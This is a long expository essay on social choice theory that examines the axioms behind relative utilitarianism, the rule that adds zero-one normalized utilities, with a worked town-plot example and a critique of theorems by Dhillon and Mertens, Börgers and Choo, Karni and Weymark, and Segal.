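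Once there are three people, monotonicity excludes this rule. Suppose Pia also lives in the town but doesn't yet care what happens to the plot. Society has some preference based on Ruth's and Omar's. When Pia acquires preferences, any two lotteries that were tied for society and are also tied for her must remain tied. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies again, with Pia and the old society as the two people, so the new society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Ruth's and Omar's utilities enter it only through the old society's, so the ratio of their weights is the same whatever Pia wants. Under the product rule, Pia's preferences would move the point at which the weights are calculated, which could change that ratio. The same argument applies to everyone, so if people's preferences are varied enough, each person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences.

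This still allows paternalism. A rule could give people more weight the closer their preferences were to some approved set of tastes. It would satisfy anonymity, since anybody with the approved tastes would get the same extra weight.

Independence of redundant alternatives also excludes paternalism. Suppose Ruth's utility for the hall rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and we want to know whether her weight changes. Her weight depends only on her own preferences, so we can choose Omar's freely. Suppose he likes only the park and finds the library, the car park and the hall equally bad, and nobody else cares about the plot. Both before and after the change, some lottery between the library and the car park is exactly as good to Ruth as the hall. Omar is indifferent between that lottery and the hall, so the hall is redundant in both cases, and society's preferences over lotteries on the other three options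 stay the same. Those preferences determine the ratio of Ruth's weight to Omar's. Omar's weight hasn't changed, because his preferences haven't, so Ruth's hasn't changed either.

By changing one option at a time in this way, we can turn any preferences Ruth might have into any others, so her weight is the same whatever she wants. Without anonymity, the proof shows only that each person has a fixed weight, which could differ between people. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and the sum with equal weights is relative utilitarianism.

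The theorem assumes no way to compare people's utilities, but the rule it derives compares them completely. Dhillon says that all the axioms together produce the comparison, but that if one had to single out an axiom, it would be anonymity, because it rules out different scales for different people. I think independence of redundant alternatives matters at least as much, because the paternalistic rule also satisfies anonymity. Anonymity leads to equal weights on zero-one utilities only once the other axioms have established that a person's weight doesn't depend on their preferences.

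### Why ordinary continuity is impossible

Most axiom systems of this kind include some requirement that tiny changes in people's preferences don't cause big changes in society's. In its ordinary form, relative utilitarianism violates it. Börgers and Choo give an example with three options, in which one person's utilities are (1, 0.5 + *e*, 0) and the other's are (0, 0.5(1 − *e*), 1). The totals are (1, 1 + 0.5*e*, 1). With Ruth and Omar in these roles and the park as the middle option, they look like this:

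| *e* | Park for Ruth | Park for Omar | Park total | Library and car park, each | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 | park best |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1 | park best |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1 | park worst |

Society's preference over lotteries stays the same as *e* shrinks toward 0, as long as *e* is positive. Society wants the highest possible chance of the park and is indifferent between the other two options. At 0 it becomes indifferent among all three, and below 0 its original preference reverses. This jump does little practical harm because the totals change smoothly. When *e* is close to 0, all three options have nearly the same total, so by the rule's own standard the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one.

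Other rules can't avoid such jumps either. Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1985 that no rule for combining vNM preferences is continuous in the ordinary sense, treats people alike and respects unanimity. A short argument for two people and three options shows why. Lotteries over three options form a triangle, and a vNM preference corresponds to the direction across the triangle in which lotteries get better. The possible directions form a circle. If Ruth's direction turns once around the circle while Omar's stays fixed, society's direction has to end where it started, so it makes some whole number of turns, *k*. By anonymity, turning only Omar's direction also makes society's direction turn *k* times, so turning one and then the other makes it turn 2*k* times.

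If Ruth's and Omar's directions turn together and the rule is continuous, society's direction makes 2*k* turns, the same number as when they turn one after the other. But Ruth and Omar now agree at every moment, so society must agree with them and turn exactly once. That would require 2*k* = 1, which is impossible because *k* is a whole number. Relative utilitarianism avoids this contradiction because it isn't continuous, since it jumps to indifference when Ruth's and Omar's utilities cancel out.

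A workable continuity axiom therefore has to allow these jumps. Börgers and Choo call Dhillon and Mertens's notion of continuity intricate, and explain that Chichilnisky's result would apply with a simpler one. Brandl's condition, which is stronger than Dhillon and Mertens's, treats total indifference as close to every preference. Even if society wants the park just as definitely for every positive *e*, this counts as approaching indifference, so the condition allows the jump at 0. But where society has a definite preference, a small change in people's preferences can change that preference only slightly.

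### What continuity excludes

Even with this exception, the axiom excludes rules that satisfy all the other axioms. In an example that Brandl adapts from Dhillon and Mertens, people with identical preferences form a bloc, whose total weight grows with its size but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose a bloc of *n* people gets weight *n*². If six people have Ruth's original preferences and five have Omar's, relative utilitarianism chooses the park, which gets 6.1 to the library's 6 and the car park's 5. Under the bloc rule, the two groups have weights of 36 and 25, so the library beats the park by 36 to 34.1. But if the eleven people's preferences differed from each other by a millionth, there would be no blocs, each person would have a weight of 1, and the park would win again.

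The bloc rule satisfies monotonicity, because a new member always increases the bloc's weight and so breaks ties in its favor. Yet the influence of Ruth's preferences depends on how many other people share them. Börgers and Choo use this to correct a mistake in the 1999 article. On page 483, Dhillon and Mertens assert that monotonicity implies separability, the condition that a person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. Two pages later, they give an example like the bloc rule that satisfies monotonicity but not separability. They use it to show that their theorem needs continuity, so the mistake doesn't appear to undermine the theorem.

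It is unclear why continuity belongs among axioms that are supposed to express fairness. Dhillon says that it has "no clear ethical interpretation, except on negative considerations", and quotes a remark by Mertens and Dhillon that it can show a solution to be unsatisfactory without identifying the considerations of equity that lead to the right one. The practical case for continuity is good, because nobody knows their own indifference points to six decimal places, and a rule that depends on whether six people agree exactly or only almost exactly would be impossible to apply.

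But I agree with Dhillon that continuity doesn't capture what is unfair about the bloc rule. A smoother rule could give people more weight the closer other people's preferences were to theirs. It would satisfy continuity, but it would reward people for having popular tastes in much the same way. Monotonicity is the axiom that excludes it. If the moral idea is that people shouldn't count for more because others agree with them, it would be better to assume that directly. Dhillon tried something similar by replacing continuity with a Pareto condition for groups.

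## Can simpler conditions on people's weights give the same rule?

Dhillon calls the condition for groups Extended Pareto. It applies to any division of society into two groups, where each group's preference depends only on its members' preferences. If both groups find lottery *p* at least as good as lottery *q*, so does society, and if one of the groups also strictly prefers *p*, so does society. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, points out that most voting rules already combine preferences within smaller units and then combine the results.

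We don't have to invent a preference for every possible group, because the condition determines them. If everyone outside a group is indifferent among all options, the outsiders as a group are indifferent too, so society's preference has to match the group's. A group's preference is therefore the one society would have if everyone else were indifferent.

With two people, each group is one person, so Extended Pareto is just the Pareto condition. With more people, it can exclude rules that Pareto allows, such as the bloc rule, which gives *n* people with identical preferences a total weight of *n*². Suppose two people share Ruth's preferences, while Omar and Pia each want something else. Replacing one lottery with another would lower the utility of each of the two like-minded people by 0.1 on the zero-one scale and raise Omar's and Pia's by 0.15 each. If the four are split into two pairs, with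 one of the like-minded people in each, nobody has an ally within their pair, so all weights are 1 and each pair favors the change by 0.05. But in society as a whole, the two like-minded people have a total weight of 4, so the change gains 0.3 and loses 0.4, and society rejects it even though both pairs favor it.

Dhillon and Mertens needed continuity to exclude this rule. Extended Pareto also excludes it, and has a clear meaning. It also seems to limit what a person's weight can depend on. As under monotonicity, Pia's preferences can change how much Ruth and Omar count together, but not how much Ruth counts relative to Omar. Dhillon concluded that Extended Pareto holds exactly when each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. Adding anonymity and independence of redundant alternatives was then supposed to give relative utilitarianism.

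### The counterexample

That conclusion does not hold in general. Dhillon stated it for at least four people and four options, in profiles where people's utilities vary in more than two independent directions. Börgers and Choo refuted it in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* (2017). The published theorem omits a restriction on which profiles it covers, so they first had to work out the intended statement. Dhillon confirmed their reading of both the theorem and the axiom.

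The proof of the main theorem relies on the refuted claim. The theorem also assumes anonymity and independence of redundant alternatives, which might exclude any other rules that the earlier step fails to rule out. So relative utilitarianism could still be the only rule that meets all of Dhillon's conditions, but the published proof doesn't show it. Karni and Weymark still described this as an open question in 2024. For now, the 1998 theorem shouldn't count as support for the rule, though the versions with continuity have separate proofs.

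### An exchange rate between two people

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo put conditions on the weights directly. They imagine a planner who knows everyone's preferences, chooses between lotteries on the group's behalf, and satisfies Harsanyi's conditions with strong Pareto. Suppose we find two lotteries *p* and *q* between which the planner is indifferent. Ruth prefers *p*, Omar prefers *q*, and nobody else minds which it is. With *v* for normalized utility, the planner's marginal rate of substitution between Ruth and Omar is

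(*v*_Ruth(*p*) − *v*_Ruth(*q*)) / (*v*_Omar(*q*) − *v*_Omar(*p*)).

The numerator is Ruth's gain from *p*, and the denominator is Omar's gain from *q*. Since a normalized utility is a chance of getting one's best option rather than one's worst, the rate is how many percentage points of Ruth's chance make up for one percentage point of Omar's.

Suppose the planner is indifferent between the park and the car park. Ruth prefers the park by 0.6, because it is worth 0.6 to her and the car park 0. Omar prefers the car park by 0.5. The rate is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. In a weighted sum, the planner's indifference means that 0.6 times Ruth's weight equals 0.5 times Omar's, so Omar's weight is 1.2 times Ruth's. In general, the rate between two people is the second person's weight divided by the first's. (One passage in the paper describes it the other way up, but the formula and the proofs use this version.)

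A relative utilitarian planner is indifferent between the library and the car park because Ruth gains 1 from one and Omar gains 1 from the other. The rate between them is therefore 1. Relative utilitarianism is the rule whose rate is 1 between any two people, whatever anyone's preferences are.

Sometimes there is no rate to find. If Ruth and Pia had identical preferences, no choice would help one and hurt the other, so we couldn't tell how the planner divides weight between them. Börgers and Choo therefore consider only profiles that satisfy Independent Prospects, so that each person has some pair of lotteries that matters to them alone. We can then combine a loss for Ruth alone with a gain for Omar alone and vary the probabilities. The planner sides with Ruth when Omar's gain is very unlikely, and with Omar when Ruth's loss is very unlikely. Somewhere in between the planner is indifferent,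 and we can read off the rate.

### Separability and minorities

The separability axiom requires the rate between two people to stay the same when only other people's preferences change. With at least three people, this implies that each person's weight on the zero-one scale depends only on that person's preferences.

To see why, suppose Ruth's preferences change and her weight doubles relative to Omar's. Pia's and Omar's preferences haven't changed, so their relative weights stay the same, and Ruth's weight must also double relative to Pia's. The change relative to Omar can't depend on Pia's preferences, and the change relative to Pia can't depend on Omar's, so the doubling can depend only on Ruth's old and new preferences. The argument doesn't work with two people, because separability imposes no restriction when there is no one else whose preferences could change.

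Börgers and Choo argue that separability follows from Dhillon's idea of combining preferences in steps. If a pair's joint preference depends only on the pair, then the rate between its members also depends only on the pair. Their theorem uses this only where Independent Prospects holds, but Dhillon's claim covered many more profiles.

Separability excludes planners who give extra weight to minorities. Suppose a planner gives double weight to anyone who is alone in their favorite option. Ruth likes the library best and Omar likes the car park best. If Pia also likes the car park best, Ruth gets a weight of 2 and Omar gets 1. If Pia switches to the library, Omar gets 2 and Ruth gets 1. The rate between Ruth and Omar goes from 0.5 to 2, although neither of them has changed their preferences.

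The economist Marcus Fleming used a condition of this kind in 1952 to derive a form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's own theorem didn't need it, but he defended it as plausible. In the passage that Börgers and Choo quote, he says that this condition and the Pareto condition make social choice "dependent solely on the individual interests directly affected". If two lotteries differ only for Ruth and Omar, it seems odd to let Pia's tastes decide between them. Strangely, Pia's support also adds nothing under the double-weight rule when she switches to Ruth's preferences, because their combined weight is 2, the same as Ruth's alone before.

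Still, the worry about permanent minorities is legitimate. If a town makes fifty decisions and the same tenth of its residents loses every time, equal weights don't help them, and separability rules out the most direct way to help them through the weights. They would need some other protection, such as rights that exclude certain options.

### Invariance and bad taste

A planner who satisfies separability can still give people less weight because of what they want. Suppose the planner thinks preferring a car park to a park is bad taste and gives anyone with that preference a third of the usual weight. Omar's weight then depends only on his own preferences, as separability requires.

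The invariance axiom, a narrow version of Dhillon and Mertens's independence of redundant alternatives, excludes this. Suppose only Ruth changes her mind, and only about option *b*. She ranks *b* between *a* and *c* both before and after, possibly tied with one of them, and everyone else is indifferent among all three. Then the rates between Ruth and everyone else must stay the same.

One such change may not look like much, but a few of them can turn Ruth's preferences into Omar's:

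| | Library | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's original utilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| after she lowers the park | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after she raises the car park | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| after she lowers the library | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after she raises the park | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ruth has to raise the car park to 1 before she lowers the library, because the library is her only best option and lowering it first would leave nothing at 1. At every step, one of the other two options is at 1 and the other at 0, so the changing option lies between them. As in the argument from independence of redundant alternatives, we can choose everyone else's preferences so that the axiom applies, and Ruth's weight is therefore the same in every row. This rules out the planner who dislikes car parks, who would have to cut her weight at the third row, where the car park overtakes the park.

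Even someone who thinks that some preferences are bad has a good reason to exclude this kind of paternalism, because a weight multiplies all of a person's utilities. If Omar loses two-thirds of his weight because he likes car parks, he also loses two-thirds of his influence on the choice between the library and the park, where his taste in car parks is irrelevant. A planner who thinks a particular wish shouldn't count would do better to leave it out of the person's preferences before adding up utilities.

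But invariance also excludes rules that aren't paternalistic. Dhillon gives the example of dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they all are, instead of by their range. If one person's utilities for four options are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the zero-one scale, and another's are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviations are about 0.35 and 0.5, so the first person would count about 1.4 times as much as the second. This rule doesn't depend on judging anyone's tastes, but it violates invariance because a person's weight changes when they change their mind about a middling option. Rejecting it takes a separate argument that such options shouldn't affect people's weights, and someone who is unsure about that in Dhillon and Mertens's version has the same reason to be unsure here.

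Börgers and Choo measure rates in chances of a person's best option, and this choice doesn't assume their conclusion. Karni and Weymark point out that a planner's weights depend on which utility functions we use to represent people's preferences, so any particular choice needs an argument. The choice makes no difference to separability, because the rate between Ruth and Omar would still depend only on the two of them if we measured each person's gains in standard deviations. It does make a difference to invariance, but we can restate that axiom without units by requiring the planner's ranking of lotteries that don't involve *b* to stay the same. The choice of units therefore adds nothing to the invariance axiom, which is the controversial assumption.

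### Anonymity

At this point everyone has a fixed weight, but Omar's could still be 1.2 times Ruth's. Anonymity makes the weights equal. If Ruth and Omar swap preferences, the planner should treat each of them as it treated the other before, so Ruth's weight should now be 1.2 times Omar's. But because the weights are fixed, Ruth's is still about 0.83 times Omar's. The two ratios agree only if the weights are equal.

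Formally, the axiom says that as Ruth and Omar come closer to swapping preferences, the rates approach the swapped rates. They can never swap exactly, because no preference is open to both of them. Börgers and Choo's set of profiles lets each person's preferences vary independently of everyone else's, so if a preference were open to both, some profile would give it to both at once. Independent Prospects rules out such a profile because it doesn't allow two people to have the same preferences.

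This is a mild continuity requirement. Chichilnisky's impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out, because that theorem is about jumps in the social preference. Under relative utilitarianism the rates are always 1, so they never jump.

Anonymity rules out giving people extra weight because of who they are. That seems right for citizens of a town, but wrong for shareholders who own different numbers of shares, or for parents deciding with a small child where to live. In such cases one can drop anonymity and keep the rest of the theorem, which gives a sum of zero-one utilities with a fixed weight for each person. The planner then has to justify those weights on grounds other than people's preferences.

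### How much the theorem covers

The proof requires at least three people, for the reason given under separability. It also requires more than six times as many options as people, so Ruth, Omar and Pia would need at least 19 options. Independent Prospects can't hold unless there are more options than people, but the factor of six comes only from how the proof constructs a suitable set of profiles. Börgers and Choo defend the requirement on the grounds that there are probably many more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. That is a fair point about tax codes, but the theorem does not apply to an election with five candidates and a million voters.

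The theorem also covers only some profiles. Every profile in which no one is indifferent among all options has covered profiles arbitrarily close to it. But the set of covered profiles is artificial, and it excludes every profile in which two people have exactly the same preferences. Börgers and Choo suggest that requiring the rates to be continuous would extend the result to every case in which the planner's choices reveal a rate. The result still wouldn't tell us how the weights compare when the choices reveal no rate.

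Börgers and Choo left open whether natural axioms could give the rule for every profile, and Peitler and Schlag later found some. Their theorem allows identical and opposed preferences. It requires at least 2*n* + 4 options for *n* people, which is 10 for three people. With fewer than 2*n* + 1 options, other rules also satisfy their axioms.

Getting the same rule from simpler conditions requires a stronger independence axiom, which also covers comparable options. Each person finds a comparable option as good as some lottery over the remaining options, but the lottery may differ between people, as it did for the community hall when it was worth 0.5 to Ruth and 0.4 to Omar. Peitler and Schlag show that restricting their axiom to redundant options would allow other rules.

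The main idea of their proof is to imagine, for each person, an option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. The value of that option to society is the person's weight. By symmetry, society should be indifferent among these options, so all the weights are equal. Most of the proof is spent establishing the symmetry and extending the equal weights to situations where no such options exist.

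### A description of a planner

Börgers and Choo call their approach "positive, not normative", meaning that it concerns how a planner does compare people, not how a planner should, so they don't offer their theorem as an argument for relative utilitarianism. For their purposes, it matters whether real decision makers follow the axioms, not whether the axioms are fair. The paper doesn't investigate whether decision makers follow them. It shows only that a planner whose choices satisfy the axioms is a relative utilitarian, even if the planner doesn't know the rule.

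Checking this against a real planner would be hard because the axioms compare what the planner does under different profiles, and a town has only one profile at a time. We would have to ask the planner about hypothetical residents, or compare many similar decisions and hope that nothing else had changed. But we would at least know from the theorem what to look for. If the rate between Ruth and Omar changed when only Pia's preferences did, the planner would be violating separability, perhaps to protect a minority. If it changed when Omar started to like car parks, the planner might be judging his taste.

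Someone who wants to justify the rule can use the same mathematics, but has to defend each axiom as a requirement of fairness. Protecting minorities isn't a logical mistake, and the theorem gives a planner who does so no reason to stop. Börgers and Choo infer how a planner compares people from the planner's choices, whereas Karni and Weymark start with a moral judgment about how to compare people and derive the choices from it.

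## Does impartiality between two people lead to the rule?

Dhillon and Mertens, like Börgers and Choo, compare society's preferences across different profiles. Other economists have tried to determine the weights without such comparisons. Most of them consider conflicts between exactly two people and say when society should be indifferent between the two sides. Karni and Weymark explain that when many people disagree about a pair of lotteries, it is hard to tell which ranking fits our ethical intuitions, but we can be more confident when only two people care. By Harsanyi's theorem, a few such judgments are enough to determine the weights, because a single tie between two people fixes the ratio of their weights.

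### Giving each person their own lottery

Edi Karni took this approach in *Impartiality: Definition and Representation* (1998), which builds on an argument that Harsanyi published in 1953. Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. If the observer knew they would be Ruth, they would have to rank lotteries as Ruth does. Karni and Weymark have argued that applying this principle properly requires also considering cases where different people face different lotteries. They call a list of lotteries, one for each person, an allocation.

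A single plot can't hold both a library and a car park. So suppose that Ruth and Omar each have a plot next to their own house and care only about that plot. Their preferences are otherwise the same as before, so Ruth most wants a library and Omar most wants a car park.

Karni assumes that two people have equal utility whenever they have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst. Ruth with a library is then as well off as Omar with a car park, since each has their best option. Anything else Ruth might get also has a match for Omar. She finds the park as good as a 60% chance of her best option and a 40% chance of her worst, so it matches any lottery Omar finds as good as a 60% chance of a car park and a 40% chance of a library.

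Now compare two allocations:

| | Ruth's plot | Omar's plot |
|---|---|---|
| First allocation | park | library |
| Second allocation | car park | 60% chance of a car park, 40% chance of a library |

The first allocation puts Ruth at the 0.6 level and Omar at the bottom, and the second does the reverse. Everyone else gets the same in both. Karni's impartiality axiom requires the observer to be indifferent between the two allocations. The axiom resembles anonymity, except that Ruth and Omar swap levels of utility instead of preferences, so one profile is enough.

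The swap also determines the weights. Moving from the second allocation to the first raises Ruth's raw utility by 0.6 times her range and lowers Omar's by 0.6 times his. In a weighted sum, these changes cancel only if Ruth's weight times her range equals Omar's weight times his, so each person's weight must be proportional to 1 divided by their range. Karni applies these weights to the raw utilities, which gives the same ranking as relative utilitarianism. His full theorem needs infinitely many options, although the impartiality axiom does not.

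The axiom doesn't depend on how we measure strength of preference. If we cubed all of Ruth's utilities, her options would still have the same matches. But the assumption about levels is strong. If Omar has a painful illness, he may be worse off with his favorite building next door than Ruth is with the one she hates most.

### Leaving the standard open

Five years later, Karni (2003), in *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being*, described impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims". Karni and Weymark explain that this version adds a relation between lotteries that identifies the conflicts in which both people have equally good claims. If two lotteries are related in this way, and only two people care which one society chooses and they disagree, society must be indifferent.

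Karni doesn't specify what makes claims equal. A hospital might call two claims equal when each patient would gain the same number of years of life, and a court might do so when each party would gain the same sum of money. The standard we choose determines the weights. Suppose that, by our standard, a gain of 0.2 for Ruth on the zero-one scale is equal to a gain of 0.1 for Omar. Society can be indifferent between these gains only if Omar's weight is twice Ruth's.

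The standard does have to be consistent. If one tie between Ruth and Omar implies that his weight is twice hers and another implies that their weights are equal, no weighted sum can fit both. But many standards pass this test, and "equal treatment" gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Karni and Weymark's theorem

Karni and Weymark fill the gap with their measure of strength of preference. If *v*ᵢ is person *i*'s normalized utility, the strength of the person's preference for *p* over *q* is

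*v*ᵢ(*p*) − *v*ᵢ(*q*),

which is negative if the person prefers *q*. One can think of it as a price. Ruth prefers the park to an even chance of the library or the car park with a strength of 0.1, because she would pay up to ten percentage points of her chance of the library to get the park instead.

Without lotteries, a ranking shows little about how strong a person's preferences are. If Ruth ranks four options in order, her preference for the first over the last must be at least as strong as her preference for the second over the third, but we can't determine most comparisons from the ranking. In Franz Alt's 1936 approach, people directly compare one change with another. This also gives each person a scale, but only up to the choice of zero and unit, so we would still have to decide how one person's scale compares with another's.

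Karni and Weymark call it a two-person situation when one person strictly prefers *p* to *q*, another strictly prefers *q* to *p*, and everyone else is indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between *p* and *q* if the two opposed preferences are equally strong.

The theorem assumes that everyone's preferences, including society's, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and that the profile satisfies Independent Prospects. Under these assumptions, society satisfies strong Pareto and impartiality if and only if it ranks lotteries by the sum of zero-one normalized utilities.

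Relative utilitarianism clearly satisfies both axioms. A gain for anyone with no loss for anyone else raises the sum, and two equal and opposite changes leave it the same. To prove the converse, start with the positive weights that Harsanyi's theorem provides. For any two people *j* and *k*, take a two-person situation in which their opposed preferences are equally strong. Society is indifferent by impartiality, and everyone else's utility is the same for both lotteries, so

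*w*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ(*p*) − *v*ⱼ(*q*)) = *w*ₖ(*v*ₖ(*q*) − *v*ₖ(*p*)).

The two bracketed differences are equal and positive, so *w*ⱼ = *w*ₖ. Since this holds for any two people, everyone has the same weight.

We still need to show that a suitable *p* and *q* always exist. By Independent Prospects, there is a pair of lotteries between which only Ruth has a preference, and another pair between which only Omar does. Suppose Ruth prefers *a* to *b* with a strength of 0.3, and Omar prefers *c* to *d* with a strength of 0.1. We first match the strengths by replacing *a* with a one-third chance of *a* and a two-thirds chance of *b*, a mixture Ruth prefers to *b* by only 0.1. We then let a fair coin decide the outcome of each lottery. In *p*, heads gives this mixture and tails gives *d*. In *q*, heads gives *b* and tails gives *c*. Ruth prefers *p* by 0.05, Omar prefers *q* by 0.05, and everyone else is indifferent.

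If Ruth and Omar are the only residents, we don't need this construction. She prefers the library to the car park with a strength of 1, and he has the opposite preference with the same strength. Society must be indifferent between the two buildings, so the weights are equal and the park wins with a total of 1.1. A town with two people and three options is too small for the theorems of Brandl, of Börgers and Choo, or of Peitler and Schlag to apply.

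The theorem is less useful for a large town because it relies on Independent Prospects. Without that condition, the impartiality axiom may never apply. Suppose Pia moves to town and her preferences are identical to Ruth's. Pia cares whenever Ruth does, so Ruth and Omar are never the only two people who care, and a society that gives Omar ten times as much weight as each of the others satisfies the axiom. A continuity requirement like the one Börgers and Choo suggest might extend the result, but it would involve comparing profiles, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

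### Do equal weights require several profiles?

Harsanyi had already argued from symmetry that the weights in his 1955 theorem should be equal. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected in 1998 that a symmetry argument does not belong in a theorem about a single profile. They thought that deriving equal weights requires an anonymity axiom or some other condition that relates different profiles. They also objected that Harsanyi's weights may change from one profile to the next.

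Karni and Weymark reply that the first claim is too strong, since their own theorem derives equal weights from a single profile. The theorem also answers the second objection, because the weights are equal in every profile that satisfies Independent Prospects and so can't change from one to the next. Other theorems about single profiles usually require a great variety of preferences. For every way people could rank three options, there must be three options that they actually rank that way. For Karni and Weymark's theorem, Independent Prospects is enough because lotteries supply the variety.

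This succeeds as a correction to Mongin and d'Aspremont, but it does so by adding information. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this when they describe their profile as supplemented with strengths of preference. We can calculate from Ruth's preferences that her strength is 0.1, and from Omar's that his is also 0.1. To treat these as equal claims, we need a further assumption that we can't derive from either person's preferences.

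This assumption also replaces all three of Börgers and Choo's axioms. If a planner gives Omar less weight because he likes car parks, ten percentage points of his chance no longer balance ten of Ruth's, which directly violates impartiality. A planner who gives extra weight to minorities violates it too. Börgers and Choo's proof is longer, but it lets people who reject the rule say whether they object to separability, invariance or anonymity. Someone who rejects Karni and Weymark's axiom learns only that they disagree about what counts as an equal claim.

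### Are all dictatorships equally bad?

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, derives the rule from a judgment about dividing resources. Börgers and Choo note that Segal, unlike Arrow, keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the options. Segal (1996), a working paper of the same title, defines a social policy as a rule for dividing every possible stock of resources among the members of society. People have preferences about their own consumption and about which policy society should follow.

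Segal's key axiom is that everyone agrees it is equally bad to always give everything to one person, whoever that person is. The best policy then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is 1 divided by the highest utility they could get from society's resources.

An estate with a house and a boat shows how the axiom determines the weights. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0 for both Ruth and Omar.

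| | Ruth, raw | Omar, raw | Raw sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth gets everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Omar gets everything | 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Ruth gets the house, Omar the boat | 8 | 20 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Omar gets the house, Ruth the boat | 2 | 30 | 32 | 0.8 |

If the first two rows are equally bad, then 10 times Ruth's weight must equal 50 times Omar's. Weights of 1/10 and 1/50 satisfy this, and with them Ruth should get the house and Omar the boat. The raw sum would give Omar everything. As with zero-one scaling, the result doesn't depend on which vNM utilities we choose to represent each person's preferences.

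This explanation has a gap, because the axiom is about whole policies. Someone could think that always giving everything to Ruth is as bad as always giving everything to Omar, and still think that Ruth has the better claim to houses and Omar to boats. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, proves a related theorem about an arbitrator choosing a method for settling all disputes. Pivato closes the gap with the Strong Linearity axiom, which lets the arbitrator mix methods with probabilities that depend on the dispute. Under this axiom, if two methods are equally good overall, replacing one with the other in a single dispute makes no difference. So if two dictatorships are equally bad overall, they are also equally bad in each dispute.

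Pivato also assumes that the arbitrator prefers a method that is sometimes better for someone and never worse for anyone. An arbitrator who accepts all these axioms may leave some methods unranked, but can't prefer any other method to relative utilitarianism with zero set at the status quo. Relative utilitarianism is the only method for which the axioms guarantee this.

The axiom is harder to accept when applied to each case than when applied to policies in general. If the estate is a supply of insulin, Omar has diabetes, and Ruth could only sell the insulin, giving everything to Ruth seems much worse than giving everything to Omar.

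Segal's idea also relies on the resources being private. When Ruth gets the whole estate, Omar gets nothing, so each dictatorship puts one person at 1 and everyone else at 0. This needn't happen when people share a single option. In the earlier example with options *a*, *b* and *c*, person 1's favorite has a normalized total of 1, person 2's has 1.8, and person 3's has 1.9, so relative utilitarianism doesn't treat all dictatorships as equally bad. To use Segal's idea there, we would have to imagine extra options that are best for one person and worst for everybody else, as Peitler and Schlag do in their proof.

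Pivato has a different worry, which is whether members of society would accept the axiom. Segal expects each of them to find their own dictatorship as objectionable as anyone else's, but history suggests that even champions of democracy think their own would be "not quite as evil". Pivato therefore applies the axiom only to a neutral arbitrator. It is more plausible that an arbitrator would accept it, but this restriction gives up Segal's hope that people with only a little concern for others would all endorse the same policy.

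### Is the zero-one scale derived or assumed?

All of these arguments treat the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone, and this assumption leaves very little to prove. Karni's 1998 article makes the two ends of everyone's scale equally good, Karni and Weymark treat equal fractions of the distance as equal claims, and Segal makes everyone's full prize count the same.

A different premise about when claims are equal can lead to a different rule. Suppose we multiply each person's strength of preference by some positive number *k*ᵢ and call two claims equal when these adjusted strengths are equal. Karni and Weymark's proof still works if we replace *v*ᵢ with *k*ᵢ*v*ᵢ throughout, but society now maximizes the sum of *k*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. If someone thinks Omar's whole scale is worth three times Ruth's, the same argument leads to the car park. This person could also claim to be impartial, since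 they treat Ruth's and Omar's claims alike whenever they think the claims are equal.

The *k*ᵢ can come from a general rule rather than a judgment about particular people. For example, if we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the two-person argument leads to the standard-deviation rule. That rule violates independence of redundant alternatives, which gives Dhillon and Mertens a reason to reject it. They derive the equal length of everyone's scale in their theorem, while Karni and Weymark include it in their definition of an equal claim.

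Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive another scale from axioms that also include anonymity and a Pareto condition. They want to measure how far an option falls short of the best one, on average per person. Each person's unit is the difference between their highest and lowest utility on the Pareto frontier, which consists of the lotteries that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. An option that everyone hates can be at the bottom of everybody's zero-one scale, but it isn't on the frontier, so it doesn't affect these units.

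This choice has some merit. If nobody would ever have to accept the hated option for someone else's sake, it is unclear why it should affect how we settle their conflicts. Gonczarowski and Segev don't start from any given comparison between people, either. If we measured strength of preference in their units, the two-person axiom would lead to their ranking, so impartiality can't decide between the two scales.

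### Three defences of the scale

Karni and Weymark make their premise explicit by separating three questions: whether strength of preference means anything, whether zero-one utilities measure it, and whether we can compare it between people. They answer yes to all three, but don't claim that zero-one utilities are the only way to measure strength of preference. One could instead take the square root of one person's normalized utilities and the cube of another's. Both scales would still run from 0 to 1 and rank lotteries in the same order.

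Karni and Weymark give three reasons to prefer the plain probabilities. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea that probabilities are a natural measure of how strong a preference is, but they were writing about a single person. A probability has no unit, so 0.1 for Ruth equals 0.1 for Omar only in the way that 10% of one salary is the same percentage as 10% of another. Karni and Weymark simply assume that both numbers are in the same unit of utility.

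The second reason is simplicity. With a vNM utility, we can work out the value of any lottery from the values of the options in it. This counts against square roots, but tripling all of Omar's utilities would keep the calculation just as simple.

The third is that mixing two lotteries should keep equal claims equal. Ruth's and Omar's claims are equal when the choice is between the library and the car park. Suppose the choice is instead between an 81% and a 25% chance of the library, with the car park otherwise. Each now has 0.56 at stake, so their claims are still equal. But if we used the square roots of their normalized utilities, Ruth would have 0.40 at stake and Omar about 0.43. It would be odd for Omar to have the better claim just because chance now plays a part in both alternatives.

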